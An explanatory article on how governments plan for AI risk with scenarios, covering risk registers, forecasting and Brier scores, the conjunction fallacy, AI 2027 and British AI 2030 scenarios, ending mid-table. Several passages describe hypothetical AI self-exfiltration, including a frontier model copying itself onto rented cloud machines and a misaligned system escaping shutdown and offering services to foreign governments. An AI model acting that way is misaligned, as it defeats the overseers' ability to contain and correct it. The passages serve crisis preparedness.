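# Scenario planning for government AI risk: power concentration, gradual disempowerment and information ecosystems

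## Why governments plan for AI risk with scenarios

Scenario planning means describing several ways the future might go and checking plans against each one. Each description, called a scenario, must be coherent and possible, but it is not a prediction. Strategists and oil companies developed the method in the second half of the twentieth century, civil services later adopted it, and governments now apply it to artificial intelligence. Governments usually rank dangers using probabilities, but nobody can state these with confidence for the gravest AI risks.

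Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter such a model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition. Most writers use the term for a system that matches people at nearly every cognitive task, but they disagree about how to test for that.

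As of December 2026, frontier AI systems work largely as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of the software tasks they complete about half the time. Britain's Government Office for Science reported in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The best systems can now ordinarily do jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems surpass experts in some fields but remain weak in others. A few large companies build the frontier models, while Chinese firms lead in open-weight models. More than a billion people use AI.

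### How a risk register ranks threats

A national risk register is a government's scored list of the emergencies it thinks the country should prepare for. The British register is a good example because the government publishes much of its method. The *National Risk Register 2026*, released on 14 July 2026, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It has 95 entries, ranging from flooding to attacks on satellites.

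One department is responsible for each risk and starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments need a common standard because officials could otherwise compare the best case of one danger with the worst case of another.

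The department then scores the scenario's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, using scales that the UK government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The impact score runs from minor to catastrophic and reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. For likelihood, 1 means a probability under 0.2%, 2 means 0.2 to 1%, 3 means 1 to 5%, 4 means 5 to 25%, and 5 means over 25%. Outside experts challenge the results, and the two scores determine the risk's place on a five-by-five grid. A future pandemic, for instance, scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means officials estimate a 5 to 25% chance within five years of a catastrophe in which up to half the population falls ill.

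This lets a minister compare a flood with a terrorist attack on a single page. Planners can also group the consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of electricity, and work out the largest scale and longest duration that general plans ought to cover. (These figures are officially called National Resilience Planning Assumptions, a narrower idea than the planning assumptions discussed below.) A hospital generator, for example, works whatever caused the power cut, and the Cabinet Office argued in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) that such general arrangements give some protection even against dangers that nobody foresaw.

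### Why AI fits the register badly

The British assessment used to look only two years ahead. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer", according to the committee's 2021 report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. In March 2022 the Cabinet Office agreed to look up to five years ahead where it could. It kept the two-year limit for malicious risks because it considered uncertainty about them unacceptably high beyond that point. The 2026 guide makes the same division.

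This division oddly separates AI risks that depend on the same technical progress. A system that escaped its developer's control by accident would presumably come under the five-year rule, while a group that used the same system to seize power would come under the two-year rule. A longer horizon would not supply the missing knowledge. The Cabinet Office reasonably argued that likelihood estimates for malicious risks become less meaningful the further ahead officials look, and the same applies to much of AI.

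It is less clear whether the assessment has a minimum likelihood below which officials drop a risk. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says the assessment excludes emerging risks beyond two years or below a likelihood of one in 100,000 years. The two-year figure is out of date for non-malicious risks, and the works cited for the claim date from 2018 and 2021. The lowest band on the published 2026 scale covers everything under 0.2%, with no lower limit. The government does state the softer rule about setting aside highly unlikely extremes, and the classified method may still contain a numerical minimum.

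The larger problem is that uncertainty about likelihood can span a factor of ten or more where no statistical record exists, as the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee found. That is enough to make a ranking on the British grid nearly arbitrary. The top of each middle band is only five times its bottom, so a risk that experts place somewhere between 0.6% and 6% could land in row 2, 3 or 4, and the pandemic is in row 4. Flood estimates can be checked against a long record, but AI has no comparable record, and Mengesha and colleagues note that expert opinions on when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude.

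Some AI harms also do not happen on a particular date. British officials distinguish acute risks, events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken the economy, security or way of life over many years. They class AI as a chronic risk. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In a written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government had covered it in a separate analysis.

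The UK government published its *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, including AI, the dominance of global technology companies, and disinformation. The analysis draws on futures workshops and existing government scenarios instead of probability scores, the government's main method, which it judged "less effective" for systemic and enduring risks such as those from AI.

The two documents are connected because departments responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks make it worse. The 2026 guide gives the example of AI making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. This approach covers how AI worsens familiar emergencies, but Mengesha and colleagues object that it leaves out unfamiliar acute crises that AI itself might cause.

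Experts disagree about the probabilities of AI risks because they disagree about what sort of technology AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists briefing for American policymakers, describes three camps. One thinks AI is overrated and will stay limited. Another expects systems that may escape human control. The third sees a powerful but "normal" technology that firms and bureaucracies will absorb over decades. These camps would assign different probabilities to the same risk, and would also list different risks. Specialists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the range of possible outcomes.

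Measurements like METR's have settled some arguments about what AI can do, so the Government Office for Science seems to go too far when it says that collecting more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. But the evidence may arrive too late to inform a decision. For such cases, the Federation of American Scientists advises officials to state their assumptions openly and look for policies that perform well across several possible futures.

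### Forecasts, scenario sets and exercises

Governments have other tools besides the register. One is the forecast, which states how likely a defined event is by a defined date, so that anyone can score it afterwards. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office wrote in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report* that there was high confidence in El Niño conditions developing later in the year. That statement would be a full forecast if it gave a fixed date and a percentage instead of "high confidence".

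A scenario set describes several possible futures, usually without assigning them probabilities, as the Government Office for Science does in its five accounts of AI in 2030. A scenario can be only a few lines long. In one from the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, criminals use AI to design ransomware, attacks multiply, and firms try to hire more cyber security staff, but the labour market has too few, so many firms stay exposed. Officials can learn from this scenario without believing it will happen. Those in charge of training and those in charge of cyber security can each ask what they would wish they had done beforehand.

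In a tabletop exercise, participants play office-holders and discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis, as officials have done in the AI exercises run by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Mengesha and colleagues describe a suitable crisis, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud machines. Players would have to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal power would let that agency shut the machines down. A likelihood score doesn't help answer these questions, but in an exercise players quickly find out whether the others have answers.

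### From RAND to Singapore

The scenario method was developed by people who had no statistics to work with. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, which then worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied how a nuclear war might start and stop. No war between nuclear powers had taken place, so he wrote out imagined chains of events, step by step, and borrowed the word "scenario" for them from the film business. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explained that such sequences were meant to direct attention to causes and moments of decision.

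Pierre Wack carried the idea into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, where he led scenario work in the early 1970s. By his own account, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, the first attempt failed because the scenarios merely combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. His later scenarios started from what was already bound to happen. Some oil exporters would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground. This made a sharp price rise close to certain, though its timing was unclear. The rise came in the autumn of 1973, and Shell's reputation for foresight dates from then, but Wack put more emphasis on changing how managers saw the world.

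Singapore's civil service began scenario planning in the 1980s, and the government launched its first National Scenarios in about 1997. In *Conversations for the Future* (2017), the government's own account of its foresight work, the Centre for Strategic Futures says the purpose is to understand changes in the world around Singapore and shape the country's future, and expressly not to predict it. Peter Ho, a senior adviser to the centre, gave evidence to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, which reported that Singapore ties its scenarios to strategy and the budget cycle. In 2016 Singapore's Ministry of Manpower also built a game for rethinking existing policy, in which participants spent four rounds looking for jobs or hiring staff in three imagined labour markets.

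The centre's staff describe themselves with an old phrase about Shell's scenario team, "tolerated but not embraced". Since 2015 the centre has been part of the Strategy Group in the Prime Minister's Office, where it can see what the government is about to decide. Working that close to power makes planners more useful, but it may also make it harder for them to question what everyone around them assumes.

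### Planning assumptions and decision gaps

Planners use scenarios mainly to find the assumptions that everyone takes for granted. A planning assumption is anything that must be true for a plan to work, whether or not anyone has written it down. Suppose a welfare ministry buys an AI system from a private supplier to sort benefit claims. Under its contingency plan, if the system starts refusing valid claims, the ministry's engineers will inspect the model and decide whether to switch it off. The plan works only if the contract lets the ministry inspect the model, the ministry employs people who could understand it, and somebody can sort the claims by hand in the meantime.

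In a scenario that tests this plan, refusals triple within a week, payments are due on Friday, and the supplier cites trade secrets and will not open the model. The minister must stop the system or leave it running, with no good basis for either choice. This is a decision gap, a choice that a scenario forces on a government that lacks the authority, information, means, criterion or time to make it. The ministry has no authority to compel the supplier, and it has no criterion because nobody decided in advance what rate of wrongful refusals would justify a shutdown. A better contract would provide the authority but not the criterion. An open-weight model would remove the need for the supplier's permission, but the ministry would still need staff able to examine it.

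Actual laws rest on similar assumptions. California has required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these requirements presume some authority can trace, contain and repair whatever developers report, and that nobody has specified the government's role.

Assumptions like these are especially unreliable in three kinds of future. Power concentration means that a small group gains control over political, economic or military decisions that others can no longer check. The ministry's supplier, for example, might become too powerful to refuse. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. In that future, the clerks who could have sorted claims by hand left years ago. In a degraded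 information ecosystem, a society can no longer rely on its people, media, platforms, institutions and AI systems to learn and check facts, so the minister cannot establish whether the refusals tripled.

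## How a scenario differs from a forecast

Suppose the minister with the faulty benefits system had asked for advice two years earlier. A forecaster might have estimated a 3% chance that, in at least one week before the end of 2027, the system would wrongly refuse more than 5% of valid claims. A scenario planner would have described such a week in detail, including the Friday deadline and the uncooperative supplier. The planner would be claiming only that the week could happen and that the parts of the story fit together, without estimating how likely it was.

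The forecaster and the planner can be wrong in different ways. When 2027 is over, anyone can look up the refusals and see whether the event happened. After many such forecasts, they can also check whether the events this forecaster rates at 3% happen about 3% of the time. The planner is wrong if the story contradicts itself or depends on something impossible, for instance if the contract already lets the ministry inspect the model. Even a sound story is useless if officials learn nothing about their plans from it. According to the National Academy of Public Administration's *The Value of Strategic Foresight* (2016), people value a forecast for its accuracy, while scenarios help decision makers think through uncertainty, a benefit that is harder to demonstrate.

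Forecasters also have to word their questions much more precisely than scenario writers do. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. "Will AI damage public services?" would also fail. The question about benefit claims passes only if officials have agreed how to count a wrongful refusal.

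### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.)

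Because the error is squared, forecasters always get the lowest (best) expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% would raise that to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30.

It is hard to judge a forecaster from one outcome, because events forecast at 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. A fair test needs many questions whose outcomes are known soon. IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran a tournament of this kind from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament had hundreds of questions, mostly about events more than a month but less than a year away. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between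 10% and 90%. Tetlock's team won, and Scoblic and Tetlock report that its best members scored 30% better than CIA analysts who had access to classified information. They also concede that forecasts of events three to five years ahead become hard to tell from random guesses.

Nobody can score a scenario this way. It has no stated probability p, and no clear outcome o, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to combine elements of all five of its scenarios. The office also left out any response by the British government so that officials could test policies against the scenarios. If ministers read about a danger in a scenario and prevent it, the scenario was useful even though it did not come true.

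### Why detail makes a story less likely

Officials could assign a probability to a whole scenario, but it would be very small for any scenario detailed enough to be useful. Each added detail can lower the probability but never raise it, because two events together are never more likely than either one alone (the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A)).

Adding detail to a scenario can never make the whole scenario more likely. If a scenario has five independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%. Steps in a good scenario are seldom independent, since each helps cause the next, but the arithmetic is the same if each step is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. If tighter causal links make each step 95% likely, the chance that all ten happen rises to about 60%.

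Readers tend to find a scenario more likely when it has more detail, although adding detail can't make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The description makes feminism seem fitting, and 85% chose the second. That violates the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more likely together than either is alone.

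One objection is that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking 119 other people to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the more detailed one higher. When the question became a $10 bet, the error rate fell to 56%. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and used the same rating scale, it was 36%. Almost everyone answered correctly when the researchers removed the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, so the description seems to cause the error.

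Professional knowledge did little to prevent this error. The same researchers asked practising physicians to rank the likely symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition and partial paralysis is very unusual. On questions of this kind, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one.

The experiments closest to government planning were about future events. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman gave 245 students one of two versions of a question about the following year. Some students put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at an average of 2.2%. Others put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at an average of 3.1%.

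That July the researchers tried similar questions on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated, on average, a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated a 0.47% chance, more than three times as high, that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. (These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) No individual contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. A minister who reads a single vivid scenario also has no other version to compare it with.

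Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main instrument for judging probability. Detail makes a scenario useful for testing a plan. The Friday deadline, for example, exposes the ministry's missing criterion. But detail also makes a scenario a poor guide to how worried to be.

A danger can be more likely than any one scenario that illustrates it, because many other sequences of events may lead to the same outcome. An official who correctly judges a ten-step story improbable may overlook this and dismiss the danger too. For example, a safeguard that needs all ten of its independent parts to work, each 95% reliable, fails about 40% of the time, although each part is unlikely to fail. Likewise, the chance of losing control of an AI system is the combined chance of every route to that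 outcome, and a scenario describes only one.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Many planners go further and argue that governments should not attach probabilities to AI futures at all.

1. To choose the policy with the best expected result, officials need a list of possible outcomes, a probability for each, and an agreed view of how good or bad each one is.
2. Experts cannot supply these for advanced AI.
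3. Invented numbers do harm, because they make officials overconfident and lead them to policies that fail when something unexpected happens.
4. Officials can compare policies without probabilities, by checking how each one performs across many different futures.
5. Governments should therefore plan for advanced AI with scenarios that carry no probabilities.

To say that experts cannot supply the probabilities is to claim deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines this term slightly more broadly than most writers on AI do, including disagreement about how a system works and how to value the outcomes, as well as disagreement about probabilities. The three camps of opinion on AI that the Federation of American Scientists described disagree at least about how the system works.

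Mengesha and colleagues support the claim about harm with a British example. Pandemic influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials had ranked roughly the right danger first, but their preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. This is good evidence against planning for only one version of a threat, but weaker evidence against using probabilities, because officials did not get the probability of a pandemic wrong.

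Robust Decision Making is the best developed method for choosing without probabilities. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, offer it as an alternative to analysis built around a single best-estimate future. Mengesha and colleagues note that American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work in this general way. Both groups calculate how a plan performs in each future without estimating how likely that future is.

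Climate scientists have had the same dispute. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, built with six computer models, and maintained that nobody could assign likelihoods to them. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, replied that societies must assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. He worried that policymakers need odds to decide how much to spend, and that if experts refuse to give any, people who know less will supply their own.

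### Whether planners use odds anyway

Scoblic and Tetlock argue that every policymaker is already a forecaster because "every policy is a prediction". On this view, planners who refuse to state probabilities still rely on unstated ones.

For example, suppose preparing for a crisis costs £20 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage if the crisis came. On average, preparing saves more than it costs if the chance of the crisis is above 2% (£20 million divided by £1 billion). A ministry that knows these figures and declines to spend the money is acting as if the chance were lower. Officials might have other reasons, such as a fixed budget or doubt that the measures would work, so the calculation does not reveal exactly what they believe. But they can use it to check whether they really think the chance is under 2%.

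The choice of scenarios can also imply probabilities without stating them. *Deep Uncertainty*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that measuring robustness means adding up results across scenarios, so the answer depends on which scenarios are included, just as it would depend on a probability distribution. For example, Mengesha and colleagues deliberately put no weights on their scenarios, but they rank each government capability by the share of scenarios in which it would help, which in effect counts every scenario equally. If they added a dozen more scenarios about cyber attacks, the capabilities needed against cyber attacks would rise in the ranking, even though the actual risk would be unchanged.

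If one policy does better than another in every scenario, officials can prefer it without estimating how likely each scenario is. They can also try to avoid probabilities by judging policies only by the worst scenario in the set, but someone must then decide which disasters are plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability. The forecasters seem right that most real choices depend on odds at some point. Publishing a percentage for each scenario would not necessarily help, because the numbers would be so small and unstable. Planners could more usefully state which odds would change their decision.

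The UK Government Office for Science places estimates of each scenario's likelihood "outside the scope" of its work, but it does say how probable some trends across the scenarios are. It thinks AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030, and it expects a few companies to keep dominating the frontier. A planner can consistently judge the likelihood of a broad trend while declining to judge that of a detailed story. But the reader cannot tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%, and those would justify different budgets.

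In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) describe a workshop held with Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. They too ask readers to set aside what is most likely and consider "What if they occurred?" But they also argue that even a 5% chance of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence arriving within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan. They define superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at all or most cognitive tasks.

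The 5% in this argument is a supposition, not an estimate. If planning is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, the argument holds without the true figure, which makes it hard to attack from either side of the debate about AI. But its use is limited, because a 5% chance is enough to justify a plan, which costs little, but might not justify halting a profitable industry. Officials also cannot rank AI against other dangers until they have some idea whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

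### AI forecasts in late 2026

Expert forecasts differ widely. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In a debate two days later, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave even odds of full automation by 2040.

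Legg's Minimal AGI is a lower bar than AI that surpasses every expert, so some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from definitions, and no single event would settle who was right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison for Erdil in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%, which is well above Erdil's figure even though their deadline is a year earlier.

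For some purposes, this disagreement is smaller than it looks. On the British register's scale, 20% falls in the second-highest likelihood band and 65% in the highest. Both are far above the 5% that Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought sufficient to require a plan. These forecasters differ by a factor of about three, whereas Mengesha and colleagues wrote of experts differing by orders of magnitude. A few prominent people do not represent the whole field, and those who regard AI as a normal technology would mostly give lower numbers. Still, an official could use the forecasts to decide whether to prepare for very capable AI. They are much less useful for judging what would happen after it arrives, such as whether a company would use it to evade state control.

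Forecasting works well on questions a few months ahead, and AI programs have caught up with people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. Governments can now get many competent short-range forecasts cheaply.

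The record on AI progress is worse. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave 2.3%, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for these answers, where lower is better, are 0.95 and 0.84. An answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. This result shows that a good record in geopolitics may not carry over to AI, although one event cannot discredit a group of forecasters.

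Forecasting tournaments are least suited to the gravest risks. Forecasters get feedback on their accuracy too slowly, and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). For example, a forecast of a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 will not be scored in time to help anyone, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score it.

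### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

The simplest way to combine the two methods is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. Officials might take a scenario in which someone releases an open-weight model with expert hacking skills, and ask how likely it is that an attack would then shut down a hospital network within a year. If forecasters answer 40%, and separately give the release a 10% chance, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%. Officials can see how each estimate affects the result, and can use the 40% for planning even if they distrust the 10%.

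Conditional forecasts also suit the way people think. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both occur, and that this is one source of the conjunction error. Asking explicitly for the conditional probability makes this habit useful.

Conditional forecasts have two drawbacks. If nobody releases the model, the forecast is void and never scored. They can also mislead people who are comparing policies. Forecasters may well expect more attacks when the government has imposed emergency controls, because governments impose them when attacks are rising. The forecast could therefore be higher with the controls than without them, even if the controls reduce attacks.

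Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios and forecasts more fully. Planners first write a set of long-term scenarios, then draw up a cluster of short-term questions for each one, whose answers would indicate that the world was moving towards it. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. They suggest testing the triumphant scenario by asking whether China's economy would grow by more than ten per cent in 2023, and whether China would control a particular disputed island by the end of 2020. No single answer would establish which scenario was unfolding, but if forecasts on all the questions moved the same way, the United States might reconsider its strategy.

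Intelligence agencies have long watched for warning signs such as large troop movements. The proposal adds probabilities, so a government can react when forecasters raise the chance of an event from 10% to 20%, before anything has happened. Precise questions also make it harder for analysts to read their expectations into the evidence. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives a simpler example from the pandemic, in which leaders would be wise to plan for a long crisis if forecasters doubted that an effective vaccine could reach the public by the following spring.

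For AI, a cluster of questions attached to the British "Take-Off" scenario might include how long a software task AI will be able to complete half the time by next June, as measured by METR, and whether a leading laboratory will report that AI designed most of its experiments. Forecasters can answer both and learn within months how well they did. The weak point is the link between the questions and the scenario, which is itself a judgement. For example, nobody can score until 2050 whether Chinese growth in 2023 indicated a triumphant China in 2050. RAND has since advised intelligence analysts on fitting forecasting into scenario planning in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*.

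### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario of recent years, combines the methods in another way. It tells a single story with specific dates about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down. The writers held about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a podcast interview that they had found no good scenarios that followed events all the way through (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026).

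AI 2027 called itself a "scenario forecast" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy", so readers had some reason to take it as a prediction. But many of them misread the date. The writers picked 2027 because it was their most likely single year (the mode) for artificial general intelligence. Their medians, the years by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 10% and 2030 8%, the mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%.

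In November 2025 the writers added a note to the story explaining this. Two months later their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct several newspapers. Some articles had compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a delay. The dates given by Lifland and the lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, show that the medians had also moved later, but by less.

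| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their estimates slightly again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

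The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

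The forecast is conditional on governments not slowing the companies down. If governments do slow the companies down and no such system appears in 2027, nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong.

Because AI 2027 is so specific, its writers could also grade it against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this estimate to about 75% in July. OpenAI's annual revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while scores on a widely used programming test were 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The initial overall figure depended on the writers' choice to average over categories; averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start. This grading measures how closely one path matched events.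 It cannot show whether the writers' probabilities were sound, as a Brier score would, because they did not assign a probability to each step.

Forecasts that move out by two years and then back within twenty months are a shaky basis for a ten-year programme. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a ministry that took its deadline from the story would have loosened it in January and tightened it in November.

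Officials can use the events in the story without relying on the date. A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), keeps the same dates, but its writers think much of it would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. The original gives OpenBrain a clear lead in the United States. By early 2026 several real companies were competing closely, so the sequel gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. In the original's slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned system (one with aims its makers did not intend). In the sequel, the system escapes and offers its services to foreign governments. A plan that assumed officials would deal with one company, or that a shutdown order would be enough, might work in the original but fail in the sequel.

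## How governments build a set of AI scenarios

Officials who test their plans against a single scenario, such as AI 2027, learn mostly how those plans would fare in that scenario. Governments therefore tend to write several scenarios at once and make them differ in ways that matter for policy. They cannot cover every possible future, so someone has to choose which ones to include.

Scenario writers usually start by choosing a few critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the future but whose course is unknown. Each one becomes an axis with two or more possible outcomes. The writers then list every combination of outcomes and strike out the incoherent ones, a step called morphological analysis. Finally, they pick a handful of the remaining combinations and turn them into stories.

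### From 32 combinations to five stories

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* shows the method most clearly. A team developed the scenarios quickly in 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts in universities, industry and government, to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The government released them in April 2025.

The team began with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five axes: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each axis, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, large technology companies control the main systems at one extreme, while start-ups and open-source developers compete with them at the other. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team called this two-outcome approach an "unrealistically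 binary simplification" and used it only to shorten the list. They later scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis.

The team looked for incoherent combinations by testing each outcome against every outcome on the other axes. Five axes make 10 pairs of axes, each with four pairs of outcomes, so there were 40 pairs of outcomes to check. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes could each go either way. Three such judgements can remove as many as 24 combinations, so a few opinions about which outcomes are compatible can determine most of the list. The team removed 19 combinations and kept 13. Its methodology chapter does not name the 19, which makes it hard for outsiders to challenge those opinions.

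Experts then voted on the 13 to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting", not the five most likely. One of the five, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", combined the highest score for capability with the most open access. Yet the experts had said that very capable AI fitted best with tight control by large companies, because it would probably need so much data and computing power. The scenario was still useful because governments can use it to test any rule that depends on supervising a few known developers.

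The Government Office for Science warned that it might have missed evidence or perspectives because it developed the scenarios quickly. It also warned that parts of them would soon be out of date and that they would not suit every policy question about AI. It listed some radical possibilities separately from the five scenarios as "wildcards", including a security breach that makes a leading company's models public.

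### The 2026 scenarios

The Government Office for Science published a new set of AI scenarios with six axes in June 2026. It separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. It also moved shortages of computing power and data under the capability axis, and renamed the safety axis "security".

Each axis now runs from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean more capable AI, wider access, safer systems, heavier use, more jobs lost to AI and closer cooperation between countries. The two ends mark the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI much more capable than in mid-2026, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

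| Scenario | What happens by 2030 | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, a market correction hits AI firms, and AI changes less than people expected | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, open-weight models nearly catch up, and attackers outpace defenders | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
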